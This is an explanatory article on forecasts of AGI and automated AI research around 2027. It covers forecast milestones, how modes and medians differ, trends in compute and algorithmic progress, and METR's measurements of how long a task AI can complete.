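# Forecasts of a jump in AI capability by 2027, and the case for and against short AGI timelines

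## What the forecasts predict and how to read them

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Most timelines concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all intellectual work at the level of skilled humans, and the published dates vary widely. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to take over AI research from humans will probably arrive during 2027. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group's earlier *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had already made the year famous by describing step by step how AI might pass human ability by then. AI academics surveyed in 2023 gave a median date for AGI of 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. Other researchers doubt that present methods lead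 to AGI at all and expect that new ones must be found first. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) described the alarmed forecasters as a small circle whose premises remain hotly contested.

Part of this gap comes from disagreement about AI. Much of the rest arises because forecasters predict dates for different milestones and quote different statistics, often with a condition that is missing from the headline.

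### How developers build a language model

The forecasts mostly concern large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude. Such a model is a neural network, which uses a huge collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict each next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. After many billions of predictions, the network holds a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably do what a user asks.

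Further training deals with that, and much of it is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a simple test, such as whether a program runs correctly. Automatic tests are cheap and their results are hard to dispute, so this kind of training suits mathematics and programming, where such tests are often available. One of the main disagreements among the forecasts is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to grade.

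An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. The program gives the model a goal, passes its output to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results, and repeats the cycle until the task is done or the attempt fails. Once a company has trained a model, it can run as many copies at once as its chips allow. The model's weights usually stay fixed after training, so an agent can consult notes on last week's work but does not improve on the job as a new employee would. Researchers call this missing ability continual learning. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, is skeptical of most lists of AI's limitations but considers this one plausible.

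### The milestones

The AI Futures Project's milestones follow the order in which AI might take over an AI company's work, starting with programming. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines a *superhuman coder* as AI that meets two conditions. The company can run 30 times as many agents as it has human research engineers using 5% of its computing budget, and the agents finish coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as its best engineer. A company with 100 research engineers could thus run 3,000 agents, each doing in an average of one hour what takes its best engineer 30 hours. The definition covers writing the code for an experiment but not deciding which experiments are worth running.

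The group's later forecasts instead use the *automated coder*, whose definition has no multiples of 30. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as AI good enough at software engineering that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. A company could prefer AI alone to engineers alone and still do better with both, so engineers may still have something to contribute after an automated coder arrives.

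Research also takes what forecasters call research taste, which is judgment about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from them. A *superhuman AI researcher* matches the best human in research taste. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) said this system would fully automate AI research and make all human researchers obsolete. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues were describing the milestone, roughly, as the point where a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best researchers without AI. That seems an easier test to pass, for the reason just given about engineers.

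*Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of intellectual work, including law, medicine and management as well as computing. The AI Futures Project means TED-AI when it gives a date for "AGI". It defines *superintelligence*, a later milestone, as AI that exceeds the best humans by twice as much as the best humans exceed the median professional, again across virtually all cognitive tasks.

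A forecast date for one milestone is little guide to the next unless the forecaster also estimates the time between them. In December 2025 Eli Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within a year and a 60% chance that it would follow within three, leaving 40% for a longer wait or no arrival at all. In some of the model's simulations, AI goes from superhuman researcher to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades and further progress has to wait for more computing power. So it is consistent to expect fully automated coding in 2027 and superintelligence in the late 2030s. Even in the November 2026 forecast, where a superhuman AI researcher is likely in 2027, TED-AI has only a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

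Outside this group, the vocabulary is looser. *Concepts in advanced AI governance*, a literature review, notes that newer terms such as "frontier AI", which are often used interchangeably, add to older ones such as "strong AI", AGI and "transformative AI". Henry Papadatos, who directs the French organisation SaferAI, said that the term AGI made sense when AI systems could only play chess or Go, but means less now that they are already fairly general. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relayed his remarks from The Guardian. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, but without a more precise definition of that term, nobody can say afterwards whether the prediction failed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* supplies such a definition, and its author used it to put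 the chance of the prediction coming true at about 6%.

### The likeliest year, the median and the mean

A careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Suppose that someone at the start of 2026 gives these chances for the arrival of some milestone (the figures are invented):

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of arrival by its end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
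| 2028 | 12% | 38% |
| 2029 | 9% | 47% |
| 2030 | 7% | 54% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 74% |
| 2036–2045 | 14% (1.4% a year) | 88% |
| 2046–2085 | 12% (0.3% a year) | 100% |

The mode, the most likely single year, is 2027. The median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%, falls in 2030. The mean, the average of all the years weighted by their chances, is about 2035. All three describe the same opinion, so the forecaster can truthfully say both that 2027 is the most likely year and that there are about three chances in four that the predicted event will come later.

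The three figures differ because the distribution is skewed. The milestone cannot arrive in the past, but it could arrive decades from now. There is also a reason specific to AI, according to a reply on the AI Futures Project blog: growth in computing power and in the number of researchers slows further into the future, so a milestone that isn't reached in the next few years can arrive much later. These late dates affect the mean most. If the last 12% in the table were around 2100 instead of the 2060s, the mean would move to about 2039, while the mode and median would not change. If the forecaster gave any chance to "never", the mean would not be finite. Forecasters therefore mostly quote medians, along with a low and a high percentile.

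Real forecasts have the same shape. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives separate distributions for the arrival of the automated coder. Lifland's median was January 2030. His 10th percentile, the date by which he saw a one-in-ten chance, was June 2027, and his 90th was October 2070, so his range extends two and a half years before the median and four decades after it. Kokotajlo's range was much narrower, with a median of November 2027 and a 90th percentile of April 2030. Their 10th percentiles are only five months apart, so most of their disagreement is about how long the wait could be if progress is slow.

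When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, the forecasters behind it had medians later than 2027. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the group began drafting in January 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by publication, and Lifland's was 2031. For the superhuman coder, which the story places in 2027, Lifland's median was 2030 and Jurkovic's was 2028. In a foreword added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 was their modal year, the one they considered most likely, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Scott Alexander, the co-author who wrote much of the prose, had subtitled his own announcement, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". It is reasonable to set a story in the most likely year, since it has to happen in some particular year. But many readers assume that the forecasters expect the events in that year, when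 even the most likely year can be unlikely.

When the AI Futures Project published longer forecasts at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median or model output and reported the difference as a change of mind. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected them in January 2026. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. Both are real delays, but smaller than the headlines suggested, particularly for Kokotajlo. The newspapers had also reported the date a model gives when every input is set to its median value, which is easy to mistake for a median forecast. Because the inputs interact, that date can differ a good deal from the median of thousands of runs with varied inputs. It also leaves out the forecaster's own allowance for the model being wrong.

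### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Nearly all the early dates are conditional. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown by governments or AI companies, and no serious disruption of supply chains. The August 2026 forecasts assumed that developers would go as fast as technically feasible, and the November ones assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown".

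Assuming no slowdown in AI development can change a forecast's conclusion. Suppose a forecaster thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and gives a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a 60% chance without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%, so the milestone is more likely than not only if we assume no slowdown. This assumption is especially important because Lifland and colleagues use their forecast to argue for a pause. If companies or governments take that advice, an uneventful 2027 would not show that the forecast was wrong.

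Some long-range surveys ask respondents when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. A respondent who gives AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it does, is giving it a 35% chance (half of 70%) of arriving by 2050. The respondent's unconditional median is therefore later than 2050, and a reader who sees only "median 2050" will overestimate the respondent's confidence in AGI by that date.

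The conditions attached to forecasts do not explain every gap between them. In his review of the November forecasts, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that timelines should shorten but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

### Ability in the laboratory and effects in the economy

The milestones describe the leading company's internal models, which the public may not see for some time. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that public models lag internal ones by 1.2 months, with a range from about a week to six months. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR saw test scores for three internal models that outperformed any the public had used.

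Even after an AI system works, it will take time to change the economy. Firms have to buy it, trust it and rearrange work around it, and some jobs need permits, factories or physical trials that intelligence alone can't make instantaneous. Malcolm Murray, one of the writers of the International AI Safety Report, told The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, that the real world's enormous inertia will delay complete societal change. *AI 2027* allows for some of this delay in its early pages. In its scenario for 2025, personal-assistant agents struggle to find users while coding agents begin to change programming out of public view. Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI system exists from the time until it affects the physical world and the time until humans can no longer change the course of events. A forecaster may expect the system early and its effects late, and weak sales today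 are poor evidence against an early date for the system.

### The kinds of evidence

Forecasters and their critics argue from several bodies of evidence, which differ in how directly they bear on these dates.

- Trends in computing power and algorithms show how fast the inputs to AI are growing and whether that growth can last, though not which abilities the inputs will buy.
- Measurements of task length show how much work, counted in skilled-human time, AI can complete on test problems; Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that they greatly overstate what it manages in real research.
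- Models of AI-assisted research show what follows from stated assumptions about AI speeding up its own development, and the AI Futures Project concedes that only some of the inputs to its own model rest on data.
- Experiments that compare people working with and without AI can show how much of a speedup AI causes, for the people and tasks in the trial.
- Records from inside AI companies come closest to the research that the forecasts are about, but outsiders often cannot check them: as Mother Jones reported, Anthropic withheld the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary.
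- Arguments about missing abilities, such as continual learning, can identify where a trend might stop even while it still looks smooth.
- Data on adoption, running costs and deliberate pauses show what could hold back the use of AI, or its development, whatever the technology allows.
- Surveys and forecasting panels show how widely informed opinion varies, and old forecasts, once their dates have passed, show how far to trust the people who made them.

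## Extrapolating computing power and better algorithms

The simplest argument for AGI by 2027 extends two trends, the growth in computing power used to train models and developers' progress in getting more out of it. The best-known version is in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay from June 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and said that accepting this required only believing in straight lines on a graph. By AGI he meant AI that could do the whole job of an AI researcher or engineer, which is close to the AI Futures Project's superhuman AI researcher.

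### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner measures progress in orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is two OOMs, and a threefold increase is about half an OOM. He can therefore combine gains that multiply each other by adding their OOMs.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Aschenbrenner estimated in the essay's first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, that the compute behind leading models had grown by about 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year for 15 years, mainly because companies kept spending more. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much compute as its 2019 model, GPT-2.

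Aschenbrenner also counts better algorithms, treating a method that reaches the same performance with a tenth of the operations as one order of magnitude (OOM) of extra compute. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by this gain. In image recognition, where researchers published most of their methods, efficiency improved by about 0.5 OOMs a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated a similar rate for language models, with more uncertainty.

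The remaining gains come from what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", removing obstacles that keep a trained model from using what it has learned. For example, a model that must answer immediately does badly on hard mathematics, and letting it write out intermediate steps can help as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. On METR's set of agent tasks, further training, tools and better surrounding software raised the success rate of systems built on the same GPT-4 base model from 5% to nearly 40%. Aschenbrenner did not estimate the total gain from unhobbling, but he expected it to produce something like a remote employee, able to read a company's documents, use a computer and work alone on a project for weeks.

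| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 (2019–2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs |
| Total effective compute | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | From text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to agent |

The argument for AGI starts with the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, when about five orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute took language models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high schooler. The trends should supply about five more OOMs by the end of 2027. That should bring an equal jump in ability, from a smart high schooler to someone like an expert with a PhD. Unhobbling would then let the model do a job instead of answering questions.

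The total of five OOMs is a little generous, because half an OOM a year from compute and half from algorithms make only four in four years. With Aschenbrenner's best guess of two OOMs from algorithms, reaching five would take three from compute, which would require a training cluster costing $100 billion or more. He called two OOMs of compute very likely and three only plausible. If the total were three OOMs, the bottom of his range, the second jump would be only half to two-thirds the size of the first.

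### Training compute since GPT-4

Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The largest later run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), is put at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 1.4 OOMs more in 2.3 years, or 0.6 a year, slightly faster than Aschenbrenner's trend. Epoch AI estimates growth since 2020 at about five times a year (0.7 OOMs), with a 90% confidence interval of four to six times.

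Training compute grew much more slowly for the best models than for the biggest ones. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Had they followed the trend of half an order of magnitude per year, they would have reached about 18 times GPT-4's compute by the end of that period.

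OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Earlier generations of GPT had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP to continue that pattern. Epoch AI attributes the change to advances in post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers made post-training far more productive by training models to reason at length, and a model could then reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer spending $2 million on post-training now needed only $20 million of pretraining, down from $200 million, for the same performance. Using the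 new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and more training data, and OpenAI was short of time because rivals were overtaking it in coding.

More pretraining still worked for GPT-4.5, but it had become more expensive than other ways of improving a model. Some commentators took GPT-4.5's disappointing reception and GPT-5's smaller size as signs that extra compute had stopped helping. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow tested this with eight text-only models from Meta's Llama 3 family. These were all released within eight months, so they show how scores rise with compute when methods barely change. GPT-4.5 used about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute and scored at least as well as that trend predicted.

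Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. Post-training used so little compute that expanding it added little to the total, but once it approaches the size of pretraining, tripling it takes nearly as much additional compute as tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, unless a shortage of good training data prevented it.

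This history partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument. In June 2024 he suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to reason through long problems, and within months it did. But training compute turned out to be a poor guide to which model would be better. A forecast based only on training compute would have ranked GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 was stronger on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

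### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress range from threefold to 60-fold a year. The standard figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares this figure with estimates of about fourfold a year from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and about threefold a year from an analysis of the prices of open models.

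The high figures come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with the least training compute so far, and finds that the compute required falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. The estimate includes post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out, and describes catching up with an ability that some earlier model already had. A company that is catching up knows the goal is reachable and can learn from the leader, so this pace may be a poor guide to how fast the leader moves. Over four years, threefold annual progress adds about 2 OOMs, while 16 to 60 times adds between 5 and 7, at least as much as Aschenbrenner's best guess for compute and algorithms together.

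Researchers also disagree about what these numbers measure. *Ho and colleagues* use "algorithms" to cover anything that reduces the compute required, and *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of the reduction comes from better training data. It suggests that the older Llama 2 probably beats the newer Qwen3 at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, an ability nobody tests. If developers choose data to suit the abilities that people measure, efficiency will rise fastest on those abilities. A tenfold efficiency gain on benchmarks (standard tests) may then come with a much smaller gain on the other abilities a job requires.

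A more serious problem is that the essay adds the gains from compute and algorithms together, when the two may not be separate. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues' work implies for 2012–2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and measured how much efficiency fell. These innovations explained a gain of less than 10-fold, and others described in the literature explained less than another 10-fold, so at small scale they could account for less than 100-fold of the 22,000. Further experiments showed that much of the rest comes from innovations whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. The group's summary, *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, concludes that compute scaling may be driving much of what looks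 like algorithmic progress.

If that is right, a slowdown in compute would slow both of Aschenbrenner's trends. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume a similar dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, which forecasts how long a task AI can complete. In their model, investment in compute also pays for algorithmic research. The opposite view, that AI could soon improve algorithms without much extra compute, is part of the debate about AI speeding up its own research.

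### From a compute scale to a human job

Even if the five OOMs arrive, the essay's account of what they would make possible rests on comparing models with children. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a critique published by Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) disputed the starting point of that comparison, which likens GPT-4 to a high schooler. A competent high schooler can learn to drive, multiply long numbers and be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief. GPT-4 could do none of this reliably, although it could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which most high schoolers can't. Kannegieter argued that because models and people have such different strengths and weaknesses, putting both on one scale hides the weaknesses that limit the models.

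How GPT-4 compares with a high schooler depends largely on what is measured. It did much better than most high schoolers on school exams, but it was worse at learning than a preschooler, who picks up games, tools and social rules from a few examples, whereas the model's weights stayed fixed after training. A graph of learning ability would not show a rise from preschool to high school level, and extending it would not predict PhD-level ability.

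Aschenbrenner conceded that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". He explained the gaps in the models' abilities by saying that the raw intelligence was mostly there but the models were hobbled. The rise from 5% to nearly 40% on METR's tasks gives this some support, since the base model stayed the same. But the idea also makes the age labels hard to refute, because any failure can count as hobbling, even if thousands of copies of a model labelled a smart high schooler can't yet do useful AI research. A forecaster would need to say beforehand which failures would show that the intelligence itself was missing.

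The best reply to Kannegieter is to stop comparing AI to people of different ages. The argument only requires AI to become good enough at AI research, even if its abilities are uneven, and skeptics have a poor record of predicting which tasks AI will remain unable to do. Aschenbrenner's main example is MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. When researchers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5%, and its creators doubted that larger models alone would get far. A year later the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was over 90%. Kannegieter's own examples have become outdated in the same way. He cited the ARC puzzles, which test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In July 2024 the best model scored 43% on them, while people averaged 84%. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5% for Claude Opus 5 on the original version.

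This reply deals with the claim that models could not make progress on such problems. It doesn't show how many OOMs a model needs to do a particular job, and neither do high benchmark scores. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work, according to its *Our latest work*. None met the standard it would expect of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on its index of general capability. So the essay's trend lines can support a forecast of large further progress by 2027, but the claim that this progress will lead to models that can do an AI researcher's job rests on an analogy. Measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person is an attempt to replace that analogy with something better.

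### The essay's figures after one year and after two

Aschenbrenner had also raised money for an investment firm based on his thesis. This financial interest is a reason to check his numbers, which, unlike most predictions about AGI, are specific enough to check. He also wrote that perhaps a few hundred people, including himself, could see what was coming, which encourages readers to dismiss disagreement as ignorance.

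By mid-2025 the record on training compute was mixed. Growth of half an order of magnitude per year from GPT-4 would reach about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP in February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 used 4.6 × 10²⁶, more than double the trend. Claude Opus 4, released that May, was about 40% below the trend, on an estimate that Epoch AI labels speculative. GPT-4.5 would be on the trend if it used ten times GPT-4's compute, but Epoch AI estimates only 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of that.

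Aschenbrenner's infrastructure forecasts were more accurate after two years than after one. He expected the largest training cluster to grow from about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and 100 megawatts in 2024 to the equivalent of a million H100s and one gigawatt in 2026. On that path it should have had about 300,000 chips by mid-2025, but the largest training runs that companies had disclosed by then used 100,000 to 150,000. By September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the largest operating AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts, close to his forecast. He also expected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft alone planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, though some of it was not for AI.

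AI revenue initially kept pace with his forecast. He had expected a leading company's AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $10 billion by early 2025, and that January Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put his company's rate at $13 billion.

The essay's most dramatic prediction also looks less strange now. Aschenbrenner wrote that if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading laboratory would be able to train an equivalent model in a minute in 2027. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough capacity for over 225 such runs a month by the end of 2027, or one about every three hours. The essay's hundredfold gain from algorithms would cut that to about two minutes. Used for a single three-month run, the same site could supply nearly 700 times GPT-4's compute, or 2.8 OOMs,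 which is within the essay's range of two to three. It is unclear whether a company would give a whole site to one run for that long.

### Why the inputs must slow

Of the possible limits on progress, Aschenbrenner worried most about training data. Meta had trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while Common Crawl, a large public copy of the web, contains only about 30 trillion after a simple removal of duplicates. Developers can repeat data, but they gain almost nothing after about 16 passes. Aschenbrenner saw "a very real chance" that a shortage of data would stall progress, but guessed that companies would get around it by having models generate data or practise on problems. Kannegieter replied that this was faith in a future solution. He added that much expert knowledge was never written down, and that most tasks lack the clear win or loss that let AlphaGo,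 DeepMind's Go program, improve by playing against itself.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has since resolved part of this objection, but not the part about tasks without a clear score. Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford, makes the related point in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026) that companies train most heavily on abilities they care about and can check automatically, so benchmark scores now represent a model's other abilities less well than they used to.

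Chips and electricity take time to supply. Epoch AI's *Grok 4 training resources* estimates that training Grok 4 used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity and cost about $490 million. Chip supply is growing fast. The TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026, which are AI chips it makes with Google, had twice the total computing power of those it shipped in the second quarter. But total AI computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI. If the largest training run grows fivefold each year while total capacity grows 2.6-fold, that run's share of the total nearly doubles every year, which can't go on for long.

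Larger clusters also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each further tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year between starting a project and using it. Investors spending hundreds of billions of dollars will want to see what one generation of clusters earns before they pay for the next. These delays would push a trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030, the date given by simple extrapolation, to about 2035.

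Money is the firmest limit on the growth of computing power. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, and Epoch AI estimates that its spending is growing fourfold a year. Three more years of such growth would raise its spending from an annual rate of $40 billion to over $2.5 trillion. A company can keep up this pace only if its revenue grows almost as fast. OpenAI has argued that it will, because more compute makes better models, which bring in the revenue to pay for more compute.

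In February 2026, Ord predicted that AI gains from scaling compute would slow only a little that year, because companies could still expand reinforcement learning about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and roughly tenfold again after that. He expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+", with scaling perhaps half as important as before, unless someone finds a new way to use compute. Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that without a transformative commercial success by 2027–2029, training compute would afterwards grow three to four times more slowly, and progress that took six years would take 20 to 25.

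Slower growth in spending would not stop progress. If spending stayed flat while chips improved 1.4-fold a year and algorithms threefold, effective compute would still grow about tenfold every 1.6 years. The threefold figure is doubtful, however. If many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, as Gundlach and colleagues found, those gains will shrink when the runs stop growing.

Aschenbrenner agrees that the fast growth is temporary, and he uses this to argue for early dates. He reasons that nobody knows how many OOMs AGI requires, so forecasters should spread probability over OOMs and then estimate when each one will arrive. Suppose that AGI is equally likely to need any amount up to 15 OOMs beyond GPT-4 (the figures are invented). If five arrive by the end of 2027 and five more by the end of 2031, AGI has a one-in-three chance of arriving in each of those periods. If growth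 then slows to one OOM every three years, the remaining third is spread over the years to 2046. The slowdown that Ord predicts therefore makes each of the near years more likely than any later one, but it also means that a forecaster who expects AGI in the near years could be off by decades.

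## Measuring how long a task AI can complete

A time horizon measures AI ability in human working time, which avoids having to compare a model to a high schooler or a PhD. METR, the nonprofit that examined Anthropic's internal data, rates each test task by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The figure measures how hard the task is, not how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page METR updates with new estimates.

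In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Their graph spread quickly from social media to the Financial Times, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained about its spread at the time in *The latest AI scaling graph*. The graph gave forecasters a trend in AI ability rather than in compute, which is only an input. The AI Futures Project used that trend to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive.

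### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. One task that takes about an hour is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster on graphics chips. A computer can score all 170 tasks.

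METR then paid professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. They spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken by successful attempts, an average that one very slow person does not distort much. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

Next, each AI model attempted each task about eight times, inside a program that let it use tools. METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. If a task had a graded score, the model had to reach a threshold based on human performance to succeed.

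Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to describe how the success rate falls:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates h and β separately for each model. For example, using natural logarithms, a hypothetical model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86 has a predicted success rate of 80% on a 24-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on a ten-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

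The last step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. Its o3 model, from April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, an increase of nearly 12 doublings. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

METR has more confidence in the slope of this line than in any one model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, so an easy selection of tasks would lengthen every model's horizon. If all the horizons were ten times too long, the doubling time would stay the same, and a corrected forecast date would be 3.3 doublings later, or just under two years at seven months each. But this holds only if the horizons stay wrong by roughly the same factor as models improve.

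The method also works only if the time a task takes humans is a reasonable guide to how difficult AI finds it. On average it is, since human time explained 83% of the variation in how often models succeeded in the 2025 data. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), an independent reanalysis of METR's data, also finds that human time is a good signal of difficulty overall, but with a notable kink in the relationship for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. Models' time horizons passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, so the doublings in that period may not represent the same amount of improvement as earlier or later ones.

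### The published figures so far

METR has since changed both its tasks and its calculations. The brackets in the table contain its confidence intervals.

| Release | Tasks | Doubling time of the 50% horizon | 50% horizon of a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 170 | 207 days since 2019 (166–240) | o3: about 110 minutes |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | 228 | 196 days since 2019; 131 since 2023 (107–161); 89 since 2024 | Claude Opus 4.5: 5.3 hours (2.8–12.2) |
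| Correction, March 2026 | 228 | – | Claude Opus 4.6: about 12 hours (5–66) |
| Update, November 2026 | Longer and more open-ended tasks added | About 3.6 months (110 days) | GPT-6 Astra: about a working week |

METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 for Time Horizon 1.1. These changes shortened the estimated doubling time for progress since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though both estimates used mostly the same models. On the revised set, the two early versions of GPT-4 had horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. The choice of starting year affects the estimate even more, as the three doubling times for January 2026 show. A new doubling time a few weeks shorter than the last is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has sped up.

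The March correction fixed a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes when data are scarce. METR said the mistake had raised recent models' horizons by up to about 20%. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, fell from 14.5 hours to about 12.

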